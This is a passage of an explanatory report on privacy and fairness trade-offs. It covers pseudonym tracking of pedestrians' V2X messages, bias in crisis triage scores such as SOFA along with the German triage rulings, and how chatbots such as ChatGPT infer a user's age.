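ETSI leaves the balance between privacy and useful information to the individual device. In practice, the company that writes the device's software will decide, since few people will ever open the settings. ETSI also leaves the design of the consent form and the certificate policy to others. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée et al., 2022) had already pointed out the lack of security and privacy considerations for smartphones that communicate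 with vehicles. Clause 6.5.4 answers part of that criticism, but an ordinary phone owner would depend most on the parts it leaves unresolved.

Besides strangers with antennas, the operators of the certificate system might be able to follow a device. Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020), in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*, explain that these operators can recover a vehicle's long-term identity from its pseudonym, for example to exclude a faulty vehicle. If pedestrians' devices used the same arrangement, the operators could follow them despite their pseudonyms.

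### How well linking works on cars

Research on linking pseudonyms has concentrated on cars. Khodaei and Papadimitratos tested a protection called a mix-zone, an area such as an intersection where cars encrypt their messages while they change pseudonyms, so that an eavesdropper can't observe the change. The eavesdropper has to match the pseudonyms of cars entering the zone with those of cars leaving it. Using only the standard messages and the road layout, their tracking algorithm linked about 73% of pseudonyms outside the rush hour and about 62% during it, when there are more cars to confuse with one another.

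They also proposed a defence in which some cars broadcast messages on behalf of cars that do not exist. When half the vehicles did this, the share of linked pseudonyms fell from about 68% to about 18%. They designed the decoys not to disturb safety functions. A version for pedestrians would need the same property, because a car that mistook a decoy for a real pedestrian might brake hard unnecessarily.

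Escher and colleagues tested the pseudonym schedule that a European Commission platform recommends for cars. They simulated a day of traffic in Luxembourg with 214,315 vehicles and no encrypted mix-zones. Their eavesdropper listened at up to 200 junctions, learned how long cars usually took between them, and used those times to guess which car was which after a change of pseudonym. About 12% of the guesses were correct when the eavesdropper used only position and time, and 71% were correct when it also used the length and width that each car broadcasts.

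Escher and colleagues report that the eavesdropper followed more than 80% of the observed cars over their whole observed route. That figure includes many cars that never changed pseudonym while out of the eavesdropper's range, so the eavesdropper didn't have to guess which car was which. Without them, the figure for 200 junctions is about 71%, which is a fairer measure of how badly the schedule failed.

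Other radios can undo the protection. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, simulated 500 vehicles in Modena and an eavesdropper with only three antennas, each covering a radius of 50 metres. Modern cars often have a Wi-Fi hotspot that regularly broadcasts a fixed identifier. The V2X and Wi-Fi signals strengthen and weaken together as a car passes, so the eavesdropper can pair them and then recognise the same hotspot at the next antenna. RADAR scored up to twice as high as an older tracking method. It also tracked cars better when they stopped sending V2X signals while changing pseudonym, because the hotspot kept transmitting.

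### What changes when the target is on foot

None of these studies tested pedestrians' awareness messages, and their results probably do not apply to them directly. In Luxembourg, the exact size of the car contributed most to tracking, but a pedestrian's message contains only a coarse height class. Pedestrians can also stop, turn back or cut through a shop, which makes their travel times harder to predict.

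Other differences help the eavesdropper. A receiver with a radius of 100 metres picks up a car at 50 km/h for about 14 seconds, but someone on foot for about two and a half minutes, so the pedestrian is more likely to be in range when the pseudonym changes. A phone also has other radios, as the cars in RADAR did, although many recent phones disguise their Wi-Fi addresses. And a phone usually stays with one person all day, whereas a car may have several drivers.

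An invented example gives a sense of the odds. Suppose a man's phone changes pseudonym five times on his way to work, and an eavesdropper with receivers along the route has a 73% chance of linking each change. If the chances are independent, the eavesdropper follows him all the way with a probability of

0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.21

With the rush-hour figure of 62%, the probability is about 0.09. But the man walks to work every day. Over ten days, an eavesdropper with a 21% chance each day has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The eavesdropper would not know at first which reconstructed walk was right, but the true route would recur from day to day, while the wrong ones would vary.

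The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If an eavesdropper can follow 73% of people through every change and can never link the rest, the average success per change is still 73%, but the eavesdropper follows 73% of people the whole way. Real populations fall between this case and independence, because some people are consistently more distinctive than others.

A second invented case shows who those people might be. Five hundred people leave a concert, and all their phones change pseudonym at the same moment. An eavesdropper who picks one at random has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular woman. If her phone reports that she uses a wheelchair, and only one other person's does the same, the chance becomes 1 in 2. Singling out one person among 500 takes about nine yes-or-no answers that each halve the crowd, and the wheelchair field gives as much information as eight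 of them. If the two wheelchair users then leave in different directions, and the eavesdropper knows which way the woman lives, the eavesdropper can tell which phone is hers.

If she left the field blank while everyone else's phone reported "ordinary pedestrian", the blank would make her stand out. Leaving it blank protects her best when most people do the same, so the default setting matters more to her than her own choice.

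### Why phones can't change their pseudonym constantly

Using a new pseudonym for every message would make a phone's messages harder to link, but ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management* (2025) explains why this would be dangerous. A car avoids collisions by tracking the things around it, and a device that changes identity looks like a new road user. The old one stays on the car's internal map for a while as a "ghost", so a pedestrian whose phone changed pseudonym with every message would appear as many pedestrians at once.

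A period of silence around each change of pseudonym makes it harder to link the old one to the new, but a pedestrian whose phone goes silent disappears from the map and may reappear directly in front of a car. The European standards therefore lock a car's pseudonym for up to 255 seconds at a time when a collision threatens. Locking pedestrians' pseudonyms in the same way would make pedestrians easiest to follow when they are near traffic.

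A large stock of pseudonyms also lets someone use several at once to simulate road users who don't exist, which is known as a Sybil attack. ETSI describes a vehicle that fakes a traffic jam, and a prankster with a modified phone might fake a group of children in the road. Limiting how many pseudonyms are valid at once makes this harder. But a device with a small total stock must reuse old pseudonyms, which makes it easier to track.

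How often a phone should change its pseudonym is still undecided, and ETSI notes that its standards do not currently specify what should trigger a change. Under the European schedule for cars, a car takes a new pseudonym at the start of a journey and another after 800 to 1,500 metres. Walking that distance takes 10 to 19 minutes, so a pedestrian on the same schedule would often complete a whole trip under one pseudonym. Pedestrians need their own schedule, probably one based on time as well as distance.

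### What is on the roads in late 2026

Cars in Europe already send V2X messages, and anyone can listen to them. In their talk *V2X Wardriving*, Schuster and Puch (2026), two researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describe how they recorded these messages from real traffic with a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and an adapted Wi-Fi card. They could recognise a Volkswagen ID.4 from the dimensions it broadcast and the issuer of its certificate.

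They also found that the protection in use is weaker than the designs academics have been attacking. The standards recommend privacy measures, but each manufacturer implements them in its own way. Schuster and Puch report that a vehicle's identifiers change only after its electronics have shut down. Such a car keeps one identity for the whole drive, so an eavesdropper can follow it during that drive without linking identifiers. If phone makers did the same, the calculation with five changes would be irrelevant, because there would be no changes to link.

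In the recordings, one ID.4 on a motorway appeared to travel at over 580 km/h, against the flow of traffic and between the lanes. An error like that is easy to spot, but it would be much harder to notice that a phone had placed its owner two metres away, in the road instead of on the pavement. Most people standing behind parked vans never step out, so if cars braked for all of them, drivers would soon switch the function off.

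In Europe, ETSI expects a gradual move towards such automatic reactions, starting with systems that inform drivers, then driver assistance that helps to avoid collisions, and finally automated driving that avoids them by itself. For pedestrians, much of the work still consists of specifications and simulations.

In November 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, adopted final rules for cellular V2X, the newer of two competing technologies. The rules give it 30 megahertz of spectrum near 5.9 gigahertz and phase out the older technology. They determine which radio American equipment will use, but not whether pedestrians will carry it.

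American trials are more practical. *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), describes a $60 million federal programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. The Texas and Utah sites held readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026 that included protection for vulnerable road users, and Arizona's was due later in the year. During the Texas demonstration, rain was so heavy that drivers could barely see the traffic signals, but the system still detected vulnerable road users and reported the state of the lights. USDOT presents this as a success but gives no figures for missed or false detections, so the demonstration shows that the equipment can work in bad weather but not how often it does.

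### People without phones

Holstein and colleagues worried about cars that look for signals from people's devices, and this concern becomes more pressing as more people carry such devices. A driver who gets a warning for nearly every pedestrian may start to assume the road is clear when there is no warning. The people who send no signal include small children, some old people, anyone who can't afford a suitable phone, anyone whose battery is flat, and anyone who switched the function off to avoid being followed.

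A fall in average risk could conceal the harm. Suppose 80% of pedestrians carry a device, and warnings halve their risk of being hit. Suppose also that drivers become a little less watchful, which raises the risk for the other 20% by a fifth. Overall risk would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.64 of its previous level. Officials could report this as a success, although people without devices would be at greater risk than before.

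It is unclear whether drivers would relax that much, but the pilots could help to find out by recording how drivers behave around people who carry no device. ETSI recognises that a missing warning may be more dangerous than a false one, and recommends using several kinds of sensor. But it holds pedestrians and riders responsible for noticing the danger when no warning comes, which is hard for a five-year-old.

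Engineers have more control over a self-driving car than over a human driver. They can program it so that a signal can only add caution, and the absence of one never counts as evidence that nobody is there. A planner trained on data in which most pedestrians transmit might still learn to rely on the signal. Testers can check for this by rerunning scenes with the signals removed and seeing whether the car drives faster past a parked van than a car with no radio would.

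### Sharing what sensors see

Martín-Pérez and colleagues distinguish the active approach, in which pedestrians announce themselves, from the passive one, in which vehicles or roadside equipment detect them. Passive detection can also help a car that cannot see the pedestrian, if sensors elsewhere, such as on the parked van or a lamp post, detect the person at the kerb and broadcast their position and speed. Schuster and Puch list a European format for this purpose, the collective perception message.

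Such a system covers people without phones, and it needs no identifier that lasts longer than the few seconds a person is near the road. It could describe the girl behind the van as an unnamed pedestrian moving at 1.5 metres per second. The next junction would detect her as a new pedestrian, and the broadcast would not need to include anything that links the two sightings.

Detecting pedestrians with sensors instead of their phones moves the privacy risk to the sensors. A camera captures everyone who passes, including their faces, and they cannot switch it off as they could a phone. The handling of footage from cars and roadside cameras then matters more than the content of the warning message. Radar and laser scanners record much less about a person's appearance, but they may make it harder to distinguish a child from a small adult. Sensors can also miss people, and they work only where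 someone has installed them, which is more likely at a busy city junction than on a village road.

The two approaches can work together. ETSI lets a device skip a message if another station has just reported the same person, or if a map places its owner inside a building or another area where no cars drive. A phone could therefore transmit only where sensors do not already cover its owner. It would then reveal less in city centres and more on quiet roads, where there are fewer people to hide among but perhaps also fewer eavesdroppers.

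The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, favours designs of this kind in its guidelines on connected vehicles, finalised in 2021. It regards location data as especially revealing, because journeys show where people live and work and may point to their religion or sexual orientation. It advises companies to collect location only when a function needs it, not continuously by default, and to process personal data inside the vehicle where possible.

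An awareness message has to leave the phone, so it can't fully meet the ideal of local processing. The receivers can come closer to it. A car can use a message for the few seconds in which a collision is possible and then delete it, and a roadside sensor can turn its images into positions itself and send only those. Neither needs a central record of who walked where, although a city that wanted traffic statistics would be tempted to keep one.

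A phone could also listen without transmitting. Cars already broadcast their positions, so the phone could calculate whether one was about to cross its owner's path and vibrate if so. No one could use these warnings to follow the owner, but they would depend on the owner reacting in time, and someone hurrying across the road might not notice them.

Warnings to pedestrians don't always need a phone either. USDOT's *Use Standardized Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything (C-V2X) Message Protocols to Ensure Vendor Interoperability* (2025) describes a pilot in College Station, Texas, that ran from September 2023 to March 2025. When a bus was about to turn, an illuminated bus icon and a spoken "Caution Bus Turning" alerted everyone at the crossing. The pilot also tested a phone navigation app for blind and low-vision people, who may not be able to see the icon. Such an app can give more specific help,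 but its list of users reveals who has impaired sight. USDOT included clear rules on data governance among the lessons it drew from the project.

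## What must a triage system know about a patient?

On an ordinary day, an emergency department nurse ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need treatment. The nurse asks what is wrong and checks pulse, breathing, temperature and alertness. Someone with crushing chest pain goes ahead of someone with a sprained wrist, but both eventually see a doctor. This kind of triage needs little medical history and could work without the patient's name. Bartenschlager, Grieger and colleagues (2023), in *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0*, note that scarcity plays only a secondary role in such triage.

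Crisis triage begins when more patients need a ventilator or an intensive-care bed than the hospital can supply. Staff then have to decide who goes without, and the usual order of treating the sickest first can reverse, because the sickest patient may be the one a ventilator is least likely to save. Staff can largely judge urgency at the bedside, but they have to predict a patient's chance of benefiting from treatment, and almost anything in the medical record might improve that prediction.

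### A points scheme, step by step

American hospitals call their rules for such emergencies "crisis standards of care". In spring 2020, two ethicists and three specialists in lung disease and intensive care wrote a set for hospitals in Miami, which Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) describe in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm*. Patients receive 1 to 8 points, and those with fewer have priority.

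The first points come from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which grades six body systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain) from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. A total below 6 gives the patient 1 point, 6 to 8 gives 2, 9 to 11 gives 3, and 12 or more gives 4. These points are meant to predict whether the patient will survive the present illness.

Chronic illness then adds points if it is expected to shorten the patient's life. A condition expected to reduce the chance of living another five years, such as moderate dementia or end-stage kidney disease, adds 2 points. One expected to reduce the chance of living another year, such as metastatic cancer, adds 4. Only the most serious condition counts, so someone with three 2-point conditions gets 2 points, not 6.

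The total places the patient in one of three priority groups. Within a group, staff first compare illnesses that affect short-term recovery, then prefer younger patients, then essential health care workers. If patients are still tied, staff compare their exact totals, then draw lots if those are equal. The inputs differ a good deal in what they predict and whom they may disadvantage.

| Input | What it predicts | Whom it may disadvantage |
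|---|---|---|
| Alertness, graded by eye, speech and movement responses | Death from the present illness | People whose speech or movement a lasting disability impairs, such as some people with cerebral palsy |
| Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail | Death from the present illness | People with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans |
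| Listed chronic illnesses | Death within one or five years | Disabled people, and Black, Hispanic and poorer patients, who have higher rates of several of these illnesses |
| Age | Years of life remaining, and partly survival | Older people |
| Essential job in health care | Nothing about the patient, but more staff for the hospital | Anyone outside the profession, including people too old or ill to work |
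| Lottery | Nothing | No particular group |

Reducing one of these disadvantages can worsen another. Gershengorn and colleagues suggest that the tie-breakers might reduce racial bias, since members of minority groups in the United States are on average younger and more likely to work in health care. But this would disadvantage older patients.

### When the lower total goes first

Suppose two patients, P and Q, need the last ventilator. For simplicity, this example leaves out the three groups. P's SOFA total of 7 earns 2 points, and moderate lung disease adds 2 more. Q's SOFA total of 10 earns 3 points, and Q has no listed illness.

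P: 2 + 2 = 4

Q: 3 + 0 = 3

Q goes first, although P has less severe organ failure and would have gone first on that measure alone, with 2 points to Q's 3. The hospital has therefore passed over the patient who, according to SOFA, is more likely to survive this illness, because of a forecast about the years after it.

P might reasonably object that living beside a busy road, or seeing a doctor too late, partly caused the lung disease. One possible remedy is to subtract a point for patients from deprived neighbourhoods. P's total then falls to 3, the same as Q's, and the tie-breakers decide who goes first. If neither has an illness that affects short-term recovery, and P is 66 and Q is 58, Q still goes first.

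The hospital needed P's address and statistics on neighbourhood poverty to make this correction. It probably already had the address for billing, but ranking patients for a ventilator is a new use of it. The address may also be a bad guide to disadvantage. It may be years out of date, a homeless patient may have none, and a wealthy person who has just moved to a poor district would gain the same point as someone who grew up there.

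### Does the same score mean the same thing for everyone?

Gershengorn and colleagues tested whether the Miami scheme would give lower priority to Black or Hispanic patients. Between May and July 2020, nine medical students scored patients every day at two hospitals, using test results and the chronic illnesses in their electronic records. Of the 1,127 patients, scored over 5,613 patient-days, about 29% were Black and 54% were Hispanic. Neither hospital ran out of ventilators, so no one's treatment depended on the scores.

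One study compared patients' highest and lowest scores across racial and ethnic groups, adjusting for age, sex, language, insurance, neighbourhood income and other factors. Black patients' highest scores were 1.00 times those of white patients (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.12), and Hispanic patients' were 0.98 times those of non-Hispanic patients. Including chronic illness, instead of ranking by organ failure alone, lowered the priority of 16% of both Black and white patients and raised the priority of 8% of Black patients and 10% of white patients.

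If the hospitals had ever used the scheme, a separate triage team would have made the final decisions without seeing patients' race or ethnicity. Caraccio, White and Jotwani (2020), in *No protocol and no liability*, cite a survey in which only 7.7% of American hospitals' ventilator policies required such masking. They see a case for masking, because stress makes doctors' unconscious biases worse, and a case against it, because a team that cannot see who is disadvantaged cannot make up for the disadvantage. Masking protects only against bias in the team's own judgement. If the points already put a group at a disadvantage, the team receives a skewed ranking and cannot tell that it is skewed.

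*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, another group's study of 498 adults in intensive care, found that Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to fall into the lowest priority group. The difference from Miami may be partly due to the scoring scheme. Gershengorn and colleagues think that their broad SOFA bands, and their rule of counting only the worst illness, may have reduced racial differences, and they warn that their result may not carry over to schemes that penalise patients for every illness.

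A more serious limitation is that the study compared the scores with each other and not with what happened to the patients. Equal average scores are fair only if the same score carries the same risk for everyone, a property statisticians call calibration. If a score that predicts a 30% risk of death is calibrated, about 30% of the Black patients and about 30% of the white patients with that score will die.

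SOFA appears to fail this test. In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana and colleagues (2021) tested it on Black and white patients admitted to 27 hospitals with acute respiratory failure or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SOFA underestimated deaths among white patients and overestimated them among Black patients. LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results, was better calibrated but erred in the same directions. They then simulated crisis triage using the actual deaths. The scheme put 81.6% of Black patients in the lower-priority categories and wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top category.

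Their finding is compatible with the one from Miami. If Black and white patients get equal scores on average, but Black patients are less likely to die than their scores imply, Black patients should have higher priority than their scores give them. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports that Black patients in intensive care died less often than white patients with equivalent scores, across the whole range of SOFA. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, three scores including SOFA predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. The scores were better calibrated among the sickest patients, so the largest errors affect people with mild or moderate organ failure, who would be first in line for a ventilator.

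### What a correction requires

The correction that intrudes least on privacy is to remove the input that causes the error. Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA was less racially miscalibrated without creatinine, and a hospital can leave creatinine out for everyone without asking anyone's race.

Another option is to add a fact that improves the prediction for everybody. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) compares SOFA alone with SOFA plus age. These are the figures for the patients on whom the researchers checked the finished score:

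| | Observed deaths | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black patients | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic patients | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

Including age makes all three predictions more accurate, but it removes only 0.2 of the 1.6 percentage points of error for Black patients and a little under a third of the error for Hispanic patients. Age is also a protected characteristic, so older patients would bear some of the burden of treating ethnic groups more equally. Using age is easier to justify here than in a tie-breaker, because here it only helps to predict survival.

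Closing the remaining gap would probably require using race or a proxy for it. If the score included race, a hospital would rank two patients with identical test results differently because one is Black, as doctors' formulas for kidney function long did. Using the level of deprivation in a patient's area avoids recording race, but it matches race only loosely. If 60% of Black patients and 20% of white patients lived in deprived areas, subtracting a point for everyone in those areas would miss 40% of Black patients and help 20% of white patients, whose risk the score had not overestimated.

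### The disability-rights case

SOFA scores can also be misleading for disabled people. Zhu, Brenna and colleagues (2022), in *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks*, point out that the scale for alertness was designed to measure acute brain injury. A man with cerebral palsy who has never spoken clearly may lose points for his speech, even though it has nothing to do with why he is in hospital. This raises his SOFA score without any change in his chance of surviving.

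The Clinical Frailty Score can also make a healthy wheelchair user with a personal assistant look close to death, because it rises when people have difficulty moving or need help with everyday tasks such as washing and dressing. Zhu and colleagues describe a draft protocol in Ontario that relied on the score and came into use before a news report made it public. They want disabled people to help write such rules. Early in the pandemic, many disability-rights groups rejected any use of long-term survival or quality-of-life judgements as criteria, as well as rules that exclude everyone with a given condition. Critics disagree more about whether doctors may use short-term survival.

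Criteria based on how much treatment a patient will use raise similar objections. According to Caraccio and colleagues, 38.5% of the hospital policies in the survey gave lower priority to patients who would need more resources. A person with a muscle disease may take longer to come off a ventilator, and would lose priority for that reason even with an excellent chance of recovery.

The US health department's civil rights office took up many of these complaints. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the office told states to avoid blanket exclusions and not to consider long-term survival or the intensity of treatment. The researchers examined the 32 detailed state procedures that were public in June 2023. Twenty-one still considered patients' chances of surviving after leaving hospital, over periods from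 six months to five years, and up to ten years for some cancer patients. Twenty listed illnesses that could lower a patient's priority. Eleven of those excluded people with a listed illness entirely, although five of the eleven listed only conditions that lead to almost immediate death.

States' thresholds for lowering a patient's priority vary so much that they can hardly all be based on medical evidence. Oklahoma lowered the priority of people with class II heart failure, who get tired or breathless during ordinary activity. New Mexico did so only at class IV, when people have symptoms even at rest.

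Defenders of using short-term prognosis reply that more people die when doctors ignore it. Suppose twenty patients will die without a ventilator and the hospital has ten ventilators. Ten of the patients have an 80% chance of surviving on one, and the other ten have a 30% chance. If doctors choose the ten with the better chance, about 8 people survive. If they draw lots, an average of 5.5 do. The lottery leads to two or three more deaths, and some of the people who die may themselves be disabled.

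The reply is much weaker for long-term prognosis. Suppose all twenty patients have an 80% chance of surviving, but ten can expect to live another thirty years and ten another five. Eight people survive whichever ten the doctors choose. Ranking by life expectancy gains 240 years of life, compared with 140 on average for a lottery, but it turns away everyone with a short life expectancy. Gershengorn and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians tended to favour counting longer-term survival, while the general public preferred to save the most lives without counting it. Black members of the public were less likely than white ones to want to maximise years of life.

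Resource use is a harder case for the critics. A ventilator that one patient needs for twenty days could treat two patients for ten days each, so a hospital that ignores the length of treatment may save one person instead of two. The critics can still insist that doctors estimate the length for each patient rather than infer it from a diagnosis. They can make a similar point about short-term survival, since the gain of two or three lives disappears if the survival estimates of 80% and 30% are wrong. A doctor who gives a disabled patient 30% because of a misleading frailty score treats that patient unfairly and also loses lives.

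### The German rulings

Disabled people complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that no law protected them if hospitals ran out of intensive-care beds during the pandemic. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the court held that parliament had breached its constitutional duty to protect them and must act as soon as possible.

The court accepted the likelihood of surviving the acute illness as a criterion because it involves no judgement about what a life is worth. It warned against using long-term survival, because this would regularly disadvantage people whose disability shortens their life expectancy, or whose doctors merely assume that it does. In the terms of the car planner's formula, the court allowed hospitals to consider the probability of death but not to weight a life by its remaining length.

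The judges also examined the recommendations that German intensive-care doctors were using, which already ruled out decisions based on disability but treated frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of a poor prognosis. The court did not object to scales as such, which can speed up decisions and make them more consistent, but it worried that doctors would confuse needing assistance with being frail. It left the remedy to parliament, suggesting options such as having several people make each decision together, having hospitals document it, or training staff better.

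Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which allowed doctors to allocate scarce intensive care only by current and short-term probability of survival. Other illnesses counted only if they considerably reduced that probability, while age, disability, frailty, quality of life and remaining life expectancy did not count in themselves. Two experienced doctors had to agree on each decision. Under this rule, P's lung disease would matter only if it made P much less likely to survive the present illness. If it did not, P would go ahead of Q, and the hospital would not need a five-year forecast or P's address.

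The statute lasted less than three years. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, fourteen doctors challenged it as a restriction on their professional freedom, with support from the doctors' union Marburger Bund. On 23 September 2025 the Constitutional Court declared section 5c void because it is incompatible with the constitutional guarantee of occupational freedom. The federal law gazette printed the operative part of the order as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

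The court ruled that the federal parliament lacked the power to make such a rule, because it dealt with the consequences of a pandemic instead of fighting the pandemic itself. The court did not hold that the criteria were unfair, and the federal and state disability commissioners complained in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the judges had not considered the substance of the rule. The duty to protect disabled patients, which dates from 2021, therefore stands, but the states now have to fulfil it. In November 2025, Berlin's government told the city's parliament that it would work with the other states towards a uniform rule (Abgeordnetenhaus, 2025).

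### What patients pay for being known

Most patients do not notice a loss of privacy in triage itself, since the hospital already holds their records. They lose more privacy when hospitals combine records to make better forecasts. Gershengorn and colleagues counted only the chronic illnesses recorded in each hospital's own files, which they warned might be incomplete for groups with less access to care. Even after adjustment for age, uninsured patients in their study had scores about a third lower than patients with public insurance, which means higher priority, possibly because some of their illnesses had never been diagnosed.

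Linking a hospital's files to those of family doctors, pharmacies and insurers would fill such gaps. It could also lead the hospital to deny a patient a ventilator in an emergency because of an old diagnosis. Patients who knew this would have a reason to keep quiet about an illness or avoid getting it diagnosed.

European data protection law lets hospitals process health data without consent to protect the vital interests of someone who is unable to give it, such as an unconscious patient. American privacy rules let hospitals share records for treatment without the patient's authorisation. These exceptions are easy to defend, because a doctor who has to wait for a signature may miss an allergy. But they concern the moment of care, and the data remain afterwards and are easily reused. The Miami hospitals, for example, collected their scores to find out whether daily scoring was feasible. Researchers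 then used the scores to study racial disparities, with an ethics board's approval and a waiver of consent, and most patients would probably welcome that use.

The use of American Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, from 2025, is a very different case. Medicaid, which the states and the federal government run jointly, is public health insurance for people on low incomes. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that federal health officials had given immigration authorities personal data on millions of enrollees, including people in California, Illinois and Washington state. Twenty states sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, temporarily barred the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement. In late December he narrowed the ban to let immigration authorities obtain basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, of people in the country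 unlawfully, but not their medical information.

Recording the address of an immigrant without legal status puts them at risk, because officers can use it to find them. P's hospital also needed addresses for the deprivation correction, so a measure meant to help patients from poor neighbourhoods would depend on data that some of them have strong reasons to withhold.

Fear of this kind changes behaviour. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, found that about one in seven adults in immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided public benefits in 2018 for fear of hurting their chances of getting a green card. The survey predates the Medicaid transfer and concerned benefits in general, so it cannot show how many people have stayed away from doctors since 2025. It suggests that the effect reaches beyond the people a policy targets, because families include both citizens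 and non-citizens. People who stay away also leave no records, so a triage score based on records will have the least data about them.

### Software that does the ranking

SOFA is simple enough to calculate by hand, but newer tools use much more information. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes software for general practice that asks patients structured questions and looks for warning signs. It can estimate their risk with machine learning, draw on their electronic health records, and recommend self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent one or the emergency department. Some versions interpret free text, so that "feeling pressure in chest" counts as possible angina.

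Patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online consultation requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Not all online consultation systems use AI, but many patients now describe their symptoms in a form before they speak to anyone.

Most evidence about the errors of AI triage tools comes from outside general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies, of which 19 used data from real patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three, from primary care, relied on invented cases or interviews, and none measured how the software performed on real patients in routine general practice. Controlled evaluations report good overall accuracy, but studies seldom give separate results by age, ethnicity, language or income. They also seldom report how often a tool underestimates urgency in each group, which is the error most likely to kill someone.

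If developers calibrate a triage tool mainly on younger people who write fluent English, it may misjudge someone who describes pain in the idiom of another language, and advise rest when the person needs an ambulance. Experiments that add identity details to otherwise identical cases can uncover some errors, but not this one, because the wording of the complaint itself differs. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that health services set a limit on how much a tool's rate of recognising urgent cases can differ between groups, such as 5%, and review any tool that exceeds it.

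Hospital models can require even more information. Bartenschlager and colleagues trained several on 3,543 Covid patients from a European registry to predict whether someone arriving at an emergency department should go home, to a ward or to intensive care. Each model used 58 inputs, including age, sex, body mass index, earlier illnesses, symptoms, blood tests and scan results, but neither race nor address. The researchers compared the models with a simple decision tree that German emergency departments were already using. A hybrid of human rules and machine learning was best at recognising intensive-care patients.

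They also tried adding a fourth destination, palliative care, where staff relieve symptoms instead of trying to cure. For training, they assigned every patient who had died to this category. This did not improve the results, and it would have been risky if it had. A model that learns to send people to palliative care because similar patients died can reproduce whatever caused those deaths, including late arrival, poor treatment or a doctor's assumption that a disabled patient would not recover.

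## How can a chatbot tell that its user is a child?

The right answer to some requests depends on the user's age, though more for some subjects than for others. A triage nurse can look at the patient, and the hospital usually has a date of birth on file, but a chatbot has only what its user types.

Age matters most for sexual content. An adult who writes an erotic story with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, harms nobody, but few people want a chatbot to write one with a child. Age matters less for companionship. Some adults enjoy talking to a program that speaks as if it loved them, but a teenager with little experience of relationships may take it more seriously. ChatGPT for Teens, a version for under-18s, uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

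Age matters least for self-harm, because someone in a crisis needs help and not a list of methods, at any age. It makes a difference mainly when a novelist is describing a suicide or when the company must decide whether to alert a parent. A company could therefore give everyone much of this protection without knowing anyone's age, just as a self-driving car could give every pedestrian the wider margin that Pu and colleagues reserved for children and seniors.

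### Predicting age from the account

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This collects little personal data, but a child can lie without consequence. Since January 2026, OpenAI has therefore also inferred age from how people use their accounts. The software uses the general topics of a person's conversations, the times of day they are active, how long the account has existed and the age they stated, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

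If the software estimates that a user is probably under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI also defaults to the teen version when it has too little information to be confident of the user's age. This version limits gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI justifies the limits by saying that teenagers perceive risk, control impulses and respond to their peers differently from adults.

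An adult whose account has moved to the teen version gets an email and can prove their age through Persona, an outside company that checks faces and identity documents. Adults who would rather not can stay there indefinitely.

This method needs no new data, but it uses what people wrote for other purposes. Someone who asked for advice about a divorce probably didn't expect the question to count as evidence of their age. People can avoid further predictions by verifying their age through Persona, but they must show that company their face or passport, and OpenAI does not offer verification to every account.

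The software may mistake a teacher who spends every afternoon on school algebra for a pupil, or a fifteen-year-old on a parent's old account for the parent. Neither of OpenAI's descriptions gives an error rate. Outsiders have a reason to ask for one, because OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it treats as under 18, which gives it a commercial motive not to flag too many people.

### One million users

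The error rate for adults matters a great deal when most users are adults. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
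| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The classifier flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors, along with 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, who must then prove their age. It is right about 95% of adults, but there are so many more adults than minors that one in three flagged people is an adult. If only 2% of the million users were minors, it would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four flagged people would be adults.

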